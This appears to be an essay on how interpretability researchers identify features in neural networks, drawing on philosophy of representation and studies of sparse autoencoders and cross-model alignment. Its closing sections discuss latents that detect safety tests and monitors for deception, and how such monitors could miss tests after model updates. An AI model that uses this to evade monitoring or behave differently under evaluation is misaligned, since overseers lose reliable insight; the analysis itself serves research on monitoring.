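Counting links numbers to the outside world, and Benacerraf insisted that an account of numbers include it. Quine had left it out because anyone who knows a little of the theory of relations can count with any endless series. Benacerraf replied that the same reasoning would let us leave out the series too, since anyone with enough set theory already has one. Like counting in an account of numbers, the texts that trigger a feature and the words it promotes might belong in an account of features.

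### Do outside links break the tie?

Benacerraf distinguished reciting numbers, as a patient does while going under ether, from counting things, as a child does with a bag of marbles. Some philosophers want the second kind of counting built into the definition of number, a requirement they call Frege's Constraint. Bob Hale and Crispin Wright use it to choose between two foundations for arithmetic. The Dedekind–Peano axioms describe only the number series. Hume's Principle starts from counting, since it makes the number of forks equal to the number of knives exactly when we can pair them one to one. Snyder, Samuels and Shapiro reply that Hale and Wright's arguments establish at most a version of the constraint about counting things, and Snyder argues elsewhere that Hale's argument for that version is unsound. Even if the constraint holds, it doesn't favor Ernie's sets over Johnny's, because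 both boys can count marbles.

Features are different. On the regular circle of weekdays, for instance, triggers rule out candidates for Monday that position allows.

Effects can do the same. In an earlier example, two dictionaries had a "dog" latent that fired on the same texts with the same strength, but its direction was (0,1) in one and (−1,1) in the other. Take a text with the vector (2,1) and turn each latent up by one unit:

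$$(2,1)+(0,1) = (2,2) \qquad\qquad (2,1)+(-1,1) = (1,2)$$

If a later layer uses the first coordinate to set the probability of words about pets, the first change does not affect those words and the second makes them less likely. That is a reason to prefer (0,1), and nobody has found a similar reason to prefer one set as the number 3. But it assumes that changing a dog feature should not affect words about pets in general, which is already a view about what the feature represents.

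### A state that fires for Halle Berry

A theory of content is meant to explain what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue between a philosopher and an alignment researcher, gives a useful test case. A neural state fires on pictures of the actress Halle Berry, and also on a picture of a Halle Berry impersonator. We want to say that the state represents Berry and misrepresents the impersonator as her. We can take the state to be a direction in a network that names the people in photographs.

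On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske used "information" in a strict sense, in which smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, if representing were just carrying information in this sense, no state could misrepresent anything.

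A looser notion is statistical. The mutual information between a property $Z$ and a state $h$ is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is our uncertainty about the property, in bits, and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the state. Suppose that of 100 photographs, 50 show Berry, 10 show the impersonator and 40 show other people, and that the state fires on the first 60. Then

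$$I(\text{Berry};h) = 1 - 0.39 = 0.61 \qquad\qquad I(\text{Berry or impersonator};h) = 0.97$$

The state carries more information about the second property and leaves no uncertainty about it. If a state represents what it carries the most information about, this one represents "Halle Berry or her impersonator" and is not a misrepresentation.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In another standard example, a cow outside the window at night triggers someone's "horse" state, and the theory implies that the state means "horse, or cow at night". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces the general objection, that causes alone don't determine content, to Jerry Fodor. Interpretability researchers who look for a direction that fires if and only if a horse is present may reject the network's real horse direction, because its occasional errors would make it look like a direction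 that stands for several unrelated things.

Information is also too easy to find in a network's activations. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) partly predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a language model with random weights.

### Role in the system

A second theory, conceptual role semantics, explains a state's content by what the state does inside the system. The Berry state might activate others for "actress" and "Catwoman", and that is its normal role even when an impersonator has triggered it, so the theory can treat some activations as errors. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes Piantadosi and Hill's version, in which the meaning of words in a language model depends on the relations among its internal representations and not on external reference.

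If the role does not extend beyond the network, however, this view is the same as the view that a feature is its position among other features, and it has the same difficulties. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two models may have similar geometries without being sensitive to the same property of the input. Williams and colleagues mention related theories in which internal activity represents a domain by sharing its structure. Those theories face Newman's objection unless they specify which correspondences count as representation.

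Harding (2023) describes two repairs in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. A "two-factor" theory adds a separate account of reference, such as a causal one. A "long-armed" theory extends the role beyond the network, so that being triggered by Berry is part of it. In both theories, something outside the network helps determine the content.

### Use and the possibility of error

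Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria that many philosophers accept in some form.

- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The state could, at least in principle, be wrong about an input.

Harding turns each criterion into an experiment. To test whether a state carries information about a property, researchers check that a probe can detect the property in new inputs. To test whether the model uses that information, they alter the state so that probes become less certain about the property, leave other information as it was, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time. If removing the information about singular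 and plural makes "is" and "are" equally likely, the model was using that information, but if the model switches to "was", the experiment has disturbed something else.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers correct the state instead. When our network calls the impersonator Halle Berry, they change the state until probes for Berry give the true answer, "no", and again leave everything else unchanged. If the network then stops giving the wrong name, the state had misrepresented the picture. Reading the state as "Berry or impersonator" can't explain this improvement, because on that reading the state was already correct.

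The experiment works because we know the network's task. If the task were to find lookalikes for a party, firing at the impersonator would be correct. Harding stipulates the task instead of deriving it from the network, so content depends on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation much less general. It also rejects the third criterion, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing. The loss of generality seems the more serious objection here, because people who ask what a feature represents usually expect one answer, not one per task.

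Teleosemanticists try to find the task in the system's history. A heart pumps blood and thumps, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so pumping is its function even when the heart stops. Similarly, a state may have the function of indicating Berry because training shaped it to do so. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) lists two requirements, a suitable history of selection and a suitable use downstream.

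This answers the disjunction problem only if training favoured Berry over the disjunction. If somebody had labelled a few training photographs of the impersonator as Berry, training would have rewarded the state for firing at both women. The problem is harder for language models, because a model that continues a flat-earther's essay with "the Earth is flat" has predicted the next words well, which is what most of its training rewarded. The philosopher in the dialogue concludes that such a sentence is an error by our standards but not by the model's.

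Making content depend on history also has an odd consequence for duplicates. Philosophers imagine Swampman, who is physically identical to an ordinary person but has no past. According to classical teleosemantics, his states represent nothing. On this view, if a faulty disk happened to produce a file with exactly our network's weights, the resulting network would name people in photographs equally well, but its Berry state would have no content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports that the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts a similar verdict, at least for a newly formed Swampman.

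A reader who commented on the dialogue proposed doing without history and counting a state as mistaken if it leads to bad predictions. If the "horse" state makes an observer expect brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, it may well mean "horse, or cow at night". If the observer confidently expects a horse and the torch shows a cow, the observer was wrong. This proposal fits networks well, because researchers can test what a state leads a network to predict. But the prediction is wrong only because there is a cow outside, so whether a state is mistaken still depends on the world.

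### The same pictures on another planet

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical that looks and tastes like water. People there call it "water" too. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes the usual conclusion that what a word refers to doesn't depend only on what is in the speaker's head.

We can run the same argument on a network. Suppose Twin Earth has an actress with Halle Berry's name and exact appearance, whose films look the same as Berry's. Photographs of the two women match pixel for pixel, so engineers on both planets can train the same design on the same files from the same seed. Their networks come out identical to the last digit, and each has a state that fires on the same pixels and promotes the same letters. But the pixels come from photographs of a different woman on each planet, and only Earth's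 show Berry.

If content depends on who is in the pictures, the two states represent different women, even though the networks are exact duplicates. Externalists accept such conclusions. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) argues that someone could know everything about a language user's computational architecture and still be far from knowing what the user's words mean, because meaning depends partly on how other people use the words. Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), suggesting that a model trained only on text may still refer to things because its training text comes from people whose words do.

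*Machines of Meaning* accepts that the meaning of "water" differs between the planets but asks to whom it differs. For an interpretability researcher, the answer may be nobody. If someone swapped the two files overnight, no experiment on weights, activations, pixels or output text would reveal the swap. To predict what the network will do, we only need to know that the state responds to anyone who looks like the woman in the pictures. Her identity matters only for judging whether the network's captions are true.

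The third option therefore contains two views, one for links to pixels and letters, which are the same on both planets, and one for links to people, which are not. The boundary between a system and what lies outside it is not always clear. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) asks whether two copies of one network on different computers are internal duplicates, and whether a database that a system regularly consults is inside or outside the system. If our network looked up names in a database, we would have to answer the second question before we could say where the network's outside links begin.

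### Labels from causes and labels from effects

Researchers who label latents rarely choose a theory of content explicitly, but their methods imply one. The most common method labels a latent by what causes it to activate. For example, *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) ran about 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text through a language model and named each latent after the five tokens that activated it most strongly. This labeled 99% of 131,072 latents. Other researchers show a second language model the passages that activate a latent most strongly and ask it for a description.

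Another method labels a latent by its effects. Researchers multiply the latent's direction by the unembedding to see which words it favours, or turn the latent up and record which words become more likely. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared these labels with labels based on the inputs that activate a latent. Input-based labels better predicted what activates a latent, and effect-based labels better predicted what it does, often by wide margins. Combining them gave the best results on both tests, which suggests that each method misses something real.

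Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured how often a latent's causes and effects differ in meaning. An AI agent wrote separate descriptions of the causes and effects of 250 latents from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. A description of causes passed only if the latent fired on at least 80% of new texts that fitted the description and on at most 20% of near misses. A description of effects had to cover enough of the words the latent promoted without covering words it suppressed. Both descriptions passed for 215 latents, which Liu and colleagues sorted into three groups.

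| Relation between causes and effects | Share | Fires on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but connected concepts | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related words | British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

The total of 70.7% with different meanings depends on how finely we divide concepts. One latent in the middle group fires on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes", and many people would call this one legal concept. We would also expect a network trained to predict the next word to have states that respond to one thing and prepare for another. But some of the differences are large. A latent that fires on "alone" promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", which a researcher who called it the solitude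 feature would not expect.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored latents on how well they capture a pattern in the input and on how understandable their effect on the output is. Few latents scored highly on both. Steering worked two to three times as well after they discarded latents with low output scores. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) also reports many latents that fire strongly on an input but have little influence on the output.

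Even a single latent may not have a single effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B whose most activating texts were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model included such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Turning the latent up moderately often replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and turning it up a lot removed the disclaimers altogether. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. The result was cleaner for a similar latent in Gemma-2-2B, where turning it down replaced the disclaimer with answers in which the model called itself "we".

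Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found effects that no single latent produced alone. They could suppress any one of three latents in Qwen and still get a normal recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three together, some answers kept their grammar but had placeholders where the ingredients should have been. By a strict test, 7 of 72 answers showed this pattern, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they disturbed the model equally strongly in random directions. So a latent's effect on the output depends partly on which other latents are active, and we can't fully describe its outside links without mentioning other features.

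### Texts that fit the label

The impersonator makes a state fire when it shouldn't, but latents also fail to fire when it seems they should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens without using labels, since a bad label could make a latent appear to fail. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

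They tested an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they examined did well. But of 1,347 whose descriptions predicted their firing very well, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. People who compared the passages without knowing their source rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, and 83% of those that had activated it. Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity.

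These figures may understate the problem. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely or didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs.

Part of the explanation is that a specific latent can take over from a general one, as happened with the latents for word beginnings. For example, a latent for mathematics may be inactive when one for algebra fires. We could call this an error, or we could say that the first latent represents mathematics other than algebra. This is the disjunction problem in reverse. The firing pattern fits both descriptions, so to choose between them we need to know what the latent is supposed to do. The SAE's training is a poor standard for deciding this, because it rewards good reconstruction from few latents, and staying inactive on algebra may serve that aim well.

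### One content, several vehicles

Even if we settled all these questions and agreed that some state represents French text, we might not know which internal item is the vehicle of that content. If a network has two latents that fire on French text and promote French words, "the latent that represents French" doesn't pick out either one.

A vehicle can also have several contents. In Harding's example, a model fills the gap in "The man with the children [blank] at us", and the same activations may carry information about which nouns are singular and about the grammatical structure of the whole sentence. The Twin Earth networks are a more extreme case, because their identical vehicles have different contents even though the pixels or letters are the same.

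Harding's experiments illustrate the difference between the two questions. She doesn't expect to find one probe that matches the way the later layers read a property, so she tests interventions against every plausible probe. If the probes all agree, we have good evidence that the network uses information about the property. But they may read it along different directions, so their agreement doesn't establish which direction, if any, is the feature. Williams and colleagues likewise separate research on contents from research on vehicles.

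Links to inputs, outputs and the world can still narrow the search for a feature's vehicle, as they did for the two dog latents. They identify the vehicle when only one item in the network has the right causes and effects. Researchers have to establish that this is so for each feature, because a theory of content does not guarantee it.

### Is this a concession?

This option may seem to give up the claim that features have identities of their own. If a state is the French feature because French text triggers it, a duplicate of that state in another network need not be the French feature. This objection is correct about content. Twin Earth even suggests that some content isn't intrinsic to the whole network, because a perfect duplicate of the network could represent a different person.

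Giving up intrinsic content doesn't lead to structuralism, though, because we can also identify a feature by its relations to things that aren't features, such as French text. We can say which feature responds to French text without first identifying that feature's neighbours.

Someone who believes that features have intrinsic identities could also reply that "the French feature" describes an item by its relations, but that the item has a definite nature of its own. Similarly, "widow" describes a woman by her relation to somebody else, but she also has a height and a blood group, which would distinguish her from other widows. The reply could be right about a feature with a rich internal structure, such as a curved surface of activation vectors. It doesn't help much with a single direction in the residual stream, which has hardly any properties of its own once we allow for rotations.

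## When two networks have the same feature

A researcher who finds a feature for French in one model and looks for it in another has to say how the two features must be alike to count as the same. Benacerraf held that asking whether two things are the same makes sense only within a kind that has its own tests for sameness. For example, a cover version and the original are the same song but different recordings, and there is no further question of whether they are simply the same. "Feature" isn't yet such a kind, because researchers use several tests for whether features are the same, and these can give conflicting results.

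### Four tests of sameness

- **Firing.** Two latents are the same if they are active on the same inputs with similar strengths. The usual measure is the correlation between their activations.
- **Direction.** They are the same if their directions agree once an alignment, often a rotation, has translated one model's coordinates into the other's.
- **Relations.** They are the same if each has the same similarities to the other items in its own model.
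- **Effect.** They are the same if turning them up or down changes the two models' outputs in the same way.

The direction test depends on which alignments we allow, since a more flexible one can make more things match. In *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in the human visual cortex*, Lipman, Grossman and colleagues (2024) compared recordings from electrodes in the visual cortex of 19 epilepsy patients who had looked at the same pictures. Each picture gave a list of responses, one per electrode. The researchers tried to turn one patient's lists into another's by re-pairing the electrodes, by rotating the lists, and by applying an unrestricted linear map. A linear map can always fit the pictures used to find it at least as well as a rotation can, but the rotation gave the best match on new pictures. An alignment that looks good on the items it was fitted to may therefore exaggerate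 how similar two systems are.

Rotations preserve angles, so the direction and relations tests are closely related. If all the angles between directions in one set equal the corresponding angles in another, some rotation or reflection aligns the two sets exactly. The tests can still disagree if we fit the alignment to something other than these directions, such as the models' outputs.

### A case that divides the tests

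Suppose an old model has a feature that fires on texts that look like safety tests and makes the model more likely to refuse. The feature's direction is (1,0), and the direction for politeness is (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between them is 0.6. The model computes its tendency to refuse by applying the weights (1,0) to its activations, so one extra unit of the test feature raises that tendency by 1.

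A new version of the model computes refusal with the same weights, but its politeness direction is now (0.8, 0.6). Either of two latents in the new version might be the old feature. One, the "test latent", fires on texts that look like safety tests and has the direction (0, 1). The other, the "chemistry latent", fires on questions about dangerous chemicals and has the direction (1, 0).

| Does it match the old feature? | Test latent | Chemistry latent |
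|---|---|---|
| Firing | yes | no |
| Direction, with the models aligned by how they read refusal | no, perpendicular | yes |
| Similarity to politeness (0.6 in the old model) | yes, 0.6 | no, 0.8 |
| Effect of one extra unit on refusal (1 in the old model) | no, 0 | yes, 1 |

The direction result would change if we aligned the models by their test and politeness directions instead. Swapping the two coordinates turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) into (0.8, 0.6), so the old feature would match the test latent exactly.

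Which latent is the old feature? The test latent detects the same thing as the old feature, so it is useful for checking whether the new model still detects tests. Someone who wants to control refusals needs the chemistry latent, because it does the same job as the old feature. Once we know all the entries in the table, I can't see what else there is to find out, so the question has no answer until it names a more specific kind than "feature".

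### Do networks arrange the world alike?

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, a claim called universality. They had seen edge and curve detectors in several image classifiers but called the evidence anecdotal. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further and proposed that as networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

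Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest pictures according to an image model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. The overlap was greater for more capable language models. Their method is a version of the relations test, applied to whole inputs instead of features.

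Part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions even for unrelated vectors. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best match found by chance. To correct for both, they shuffled the captions many times and recorded how high the scores went by chance. One standard score, which compares all the pairwise similarities at once, correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

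You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once, since the neighbour score is local and also ignores exact distances. They added a global score that ignores distances too. It uses the shortest network of links that connects all 1,024 items, and counts how many links two models share. Across 204 pairs of models, this score rose and fell almost exactly with the neighbour score. They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on its lengths $a$ and $b$ in the two models:

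$$w = e^{-|\ln a - \ln b|/\tau}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39. At this setting the local score kept 39% of its value and the global score 35%. Any score falls as the rule gets stricter, but the advantage of larger models also shrank. So the models match much better on which items belong together than on how far apart they are.

The strongest negative result comes from *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), which searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024. The overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance but means that the two models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement. Koepke and colleagues explain the difference using a photograph of a car. The nearest item for both models may be any other car in a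 small collection, but in a large one the image model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the total, so what Gröger and colleagues call local may be quite coarse. The same doubt applies to the results of You and colleagues. Image and language models seem to agree on broad categories but differ within them.

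Even if two networks represented inputs with exactly the same geometry, that wouldn't establish that they share features. Two SAEs trained on the same network from different seeds learn different dictionaries, although the geometry they are trained on is identical.

### Translation without examples

If two models arrange texts in the same way, it should be possible to translate one model's vectors into the other's without being told which vectors belong together. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for models that turn a text into a single vector. Their system, vec2vec, learns from vectors that the two models produced for different texts. It trains a translator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones. The translator is also trained to preserve the similarities between vectors and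 to return a vector close to where it started after translating it there and back.

Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec by translating a text's vector and looking for the nearest of 8,192 vectors from the other model. On text like the training text, the nearest vector belonged to the right text in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the models. Some of these results are less impressive than they look, because three of the models were built on the same earlier model, BERT, and their vectors matched at least 99% of the time without translation. For the other pairings, untranslated vectors almost never matched, so vec2vec had found a correspondence. It was less reliable on unfamiliar material, and on medical records its accuracy for one pair of models fell to 1%.

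Translation between images and text is harder, and Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, found that vec2vec did little better than chance at it. Their method groups each model's vectors into 30 clusters and matches the clusters by their similarities to one another. It then alternates between tentatively pairing pictures with captions and finding the rotation that best fits those pairs. On average, 15.4% of captions ranked ahead of the correct one, where chance would give 50%. For CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures with their captions, the figure is 0.06%.

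Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, improved on this by combining models before aligning them. When they aligned one image model with one text model at a time, 68 of 105 attempts failed, where failure means that more than 5% of captions ranked ahead of the right one. They then pooled seven image models into one space and three text models into another, and aligned the two spaces. None of the 105 cases failed, and the average error fell from 14.6% to 1%. Pooling probably helps because the peculiarities of single models partly cancel out. The pooled spaces had more similar geometries than any single pair.

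These results support the structuralist up to a point. Relations among thousands of inputs can be irregular enough to determine which vector in one model corresponds to which in another. But Yin and colleagues warn that the score their method maximises can be high even when the matches are wrong, just as a regular circle of weekdays can fit the wrong labels perfectly. They could count the failures only because they already knew the true pairs.

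### One dictionary for several models

Crosscoders bring the comparison down to individual features. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two or more models at once. Each latent has one strength, $z_i$, but a separate direction in each model:

$$\hat h^A = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat h^B = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^B$$

Both models use the same $z_i$, so every latent passes the firing test by design. To find features that only one model has, researchers compare the lengths of the latent's two directions. A latent with length 2 in both models is shared, while one with length 0.1 in model A and 1.9 in model B belongs almost entirely to model B.

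One shared latent can help reconstruct both models, where unshared latents would take two, so training is biased towards sharing. Jiralerspong and Bricken try to offset this bias in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). They reserve 10% of the latents for what the models have in common and relax the sparsity penalty on them, which leaves the rest freer to capture what is specific to one model. The reserved latents must have identical directions in both models, so they also pass the direction test by design. A long list of shared latents is therefore weak evidence that the models would have shared them without this bias and constraint.

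Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, designed a stricter test. They trained one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model had its own encoder, which after training could select active latents without the other models. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. On the same text, with 128 latents active for each model, an average of 59 were active for all four.

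Ognev and colleagues then compared the models by several standards:

| What they compared across models | Typical correlation |
|---|---|
| How clearly a description picks out the texts on which a latent fires | 0.93 |
| How well a latent's activity captures a pattern in the input | 0.52 |
| How understandable a latent's effect on the output is | 0.48 |
| Whether a latent affects the output as its description predicts | 0.37 |

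A description that works for one model thus tends to work for the others, but a latent's effects carry over much less well. Some latents that detected particular tokens never changed the output when the researchers turned them up. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models share a set of handles but that each model uses them partly in its own way. They acknowledge that training directly rewarded the models for choosing the same latents with similar strengths. It didn't reward similar effects, so the moderate correlations for effects may be more reliable evidence of what the models have in common.

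### From one layer to the next

The same difficulty arises inside a single network. In the 12-layer transformers that Oskin trained, the directions that represent concepts turn by about 29 degrees from each layer to the next. A layer doesn't have to do much to cause this, since adding (0, 0.55) to (1, 0) turns it by about 29 degrees.

If we compare directions without an alignment, a concept can stop counting as the same feature after two layers. A turn of 29 degrees between layers gives a cosine of 0.87, which passes the common threshold of 0.7. If the next layer turns the direction another 29 degrees in the same plane, the total is 58 degrees and the cosine is 0.53, which is below the threshold.

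An alignment removes most of the problem, because the concepts rotate together. Oskin estimated a single rotation for each step from ordinary activation vectors, without using the concepts. This rotation predicted the concepts' new positions with an $R^2$ of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that they didn't move. The concepts' relations to one another therefore change little at each step, and it seems reasonable to speak of one feature that persists through these layers.

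Changes during training may be harder to explain this way. In the Pythia models Stecher and colleagues followed, the firing patterns of long-lived latents settled well before their directions did. A shared rotation could explain some of the later change in direction, but only a test like Oskin's could show how much.

### Comparing algorithms instead of features

Researchers could also ask whether two networks solve a task in the same way, instead of matching single features. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test this without describing the algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

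Nobody can check every possible network, so they generate a sample. They alter parts of a model that play no role in the task, which gives variants that should still use the same algorithm. In each round they make a variant of both models and ask two questions. Is the first model's internal state closer to that of its own variant than to that of the second model? Is the second model's closer to that of its own variant than to that of the first? They measure closeness by how well a linear map turns one set of states into the other. If there are $s$ yes answers in $n$ rounds, the score, which they call congruity, is

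$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the models use the same algorithm, a model's own variant should win only about half the time. Ten rounds would then give about 10 yes answers out of 20 and a score near 1. If a model's own variant always wins, there are 20 yes answers and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had built with known algorithms. Each checked whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using one of six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting networks, so the score also reflected partial similarity. Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary".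 Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

The method requires researchers to already know which parts of a model are irrelevant to the task, which takes a good deal of interpretability work. And because one circuit can support several interpretations, the result depends on the chosen level of description. In Benacerraf's terms, Sun and Toneva have specified a kind, "interpretation at this level", and given it a test. But two networks could pass the test as wholes, and we might still not know which latent in one is the same as the French feature in the other.

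### Following a feature into a new version

A developer who monitors a model for deception, or for signs that it recognises a test, would like to label a feature once and follow it through later versions. Ognev and colleagues tried this kind of transfer with less sensitive features. They froze a dictionary that already covered the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, then trained only a new encoder and decoder to attach the Instruct version, which has had further training to follow instructions. The frozen dictionary reconstructed the Instruct version's activations as well as an SAE made specially for that version did.

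They also followed six latents they had found by searching for particular concepts, including an evaluative one that works in two languages. In the Instruct version and two other newly attached models, these latents fired in the same contexts as before, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.99. Ognev and colleagues conclude that a latent keeps the meaning it had when they labelled it in each new model.

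This conclusion relies on the firing test. The agreement is real, but part of it comes from the method, because the new encoder learned from the original models' choices. Agreement in firing also doesn't establish agreement in effect, since the original four models agreed much less in effect than in firing.

Suppose a developer used the same method to follow a latent for recognising tests, and the latent was active half as often after an update. If it is still the same detector, the new version recognises tests half as often. But the new version may represent some tests in a way the latent doesn't detect. The developer would then report an improvement that hadn't happened, and a monitor built on the latent would miss those tests.

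The latent could also keep firing correctly but lose its effect, like the test latent in the example about refusals. The monitor would still work, but switching the latent off would not change the model's behavior. A developer who switched it off to see how the model behaves when it doesn't represent a request as a test might wrongly conclude that this representation makes no difference to behavior. To rule out both errors, the developer would have to try the latent on new texts already known to be tests or ordinary requests, and repeat the intervention in each version.
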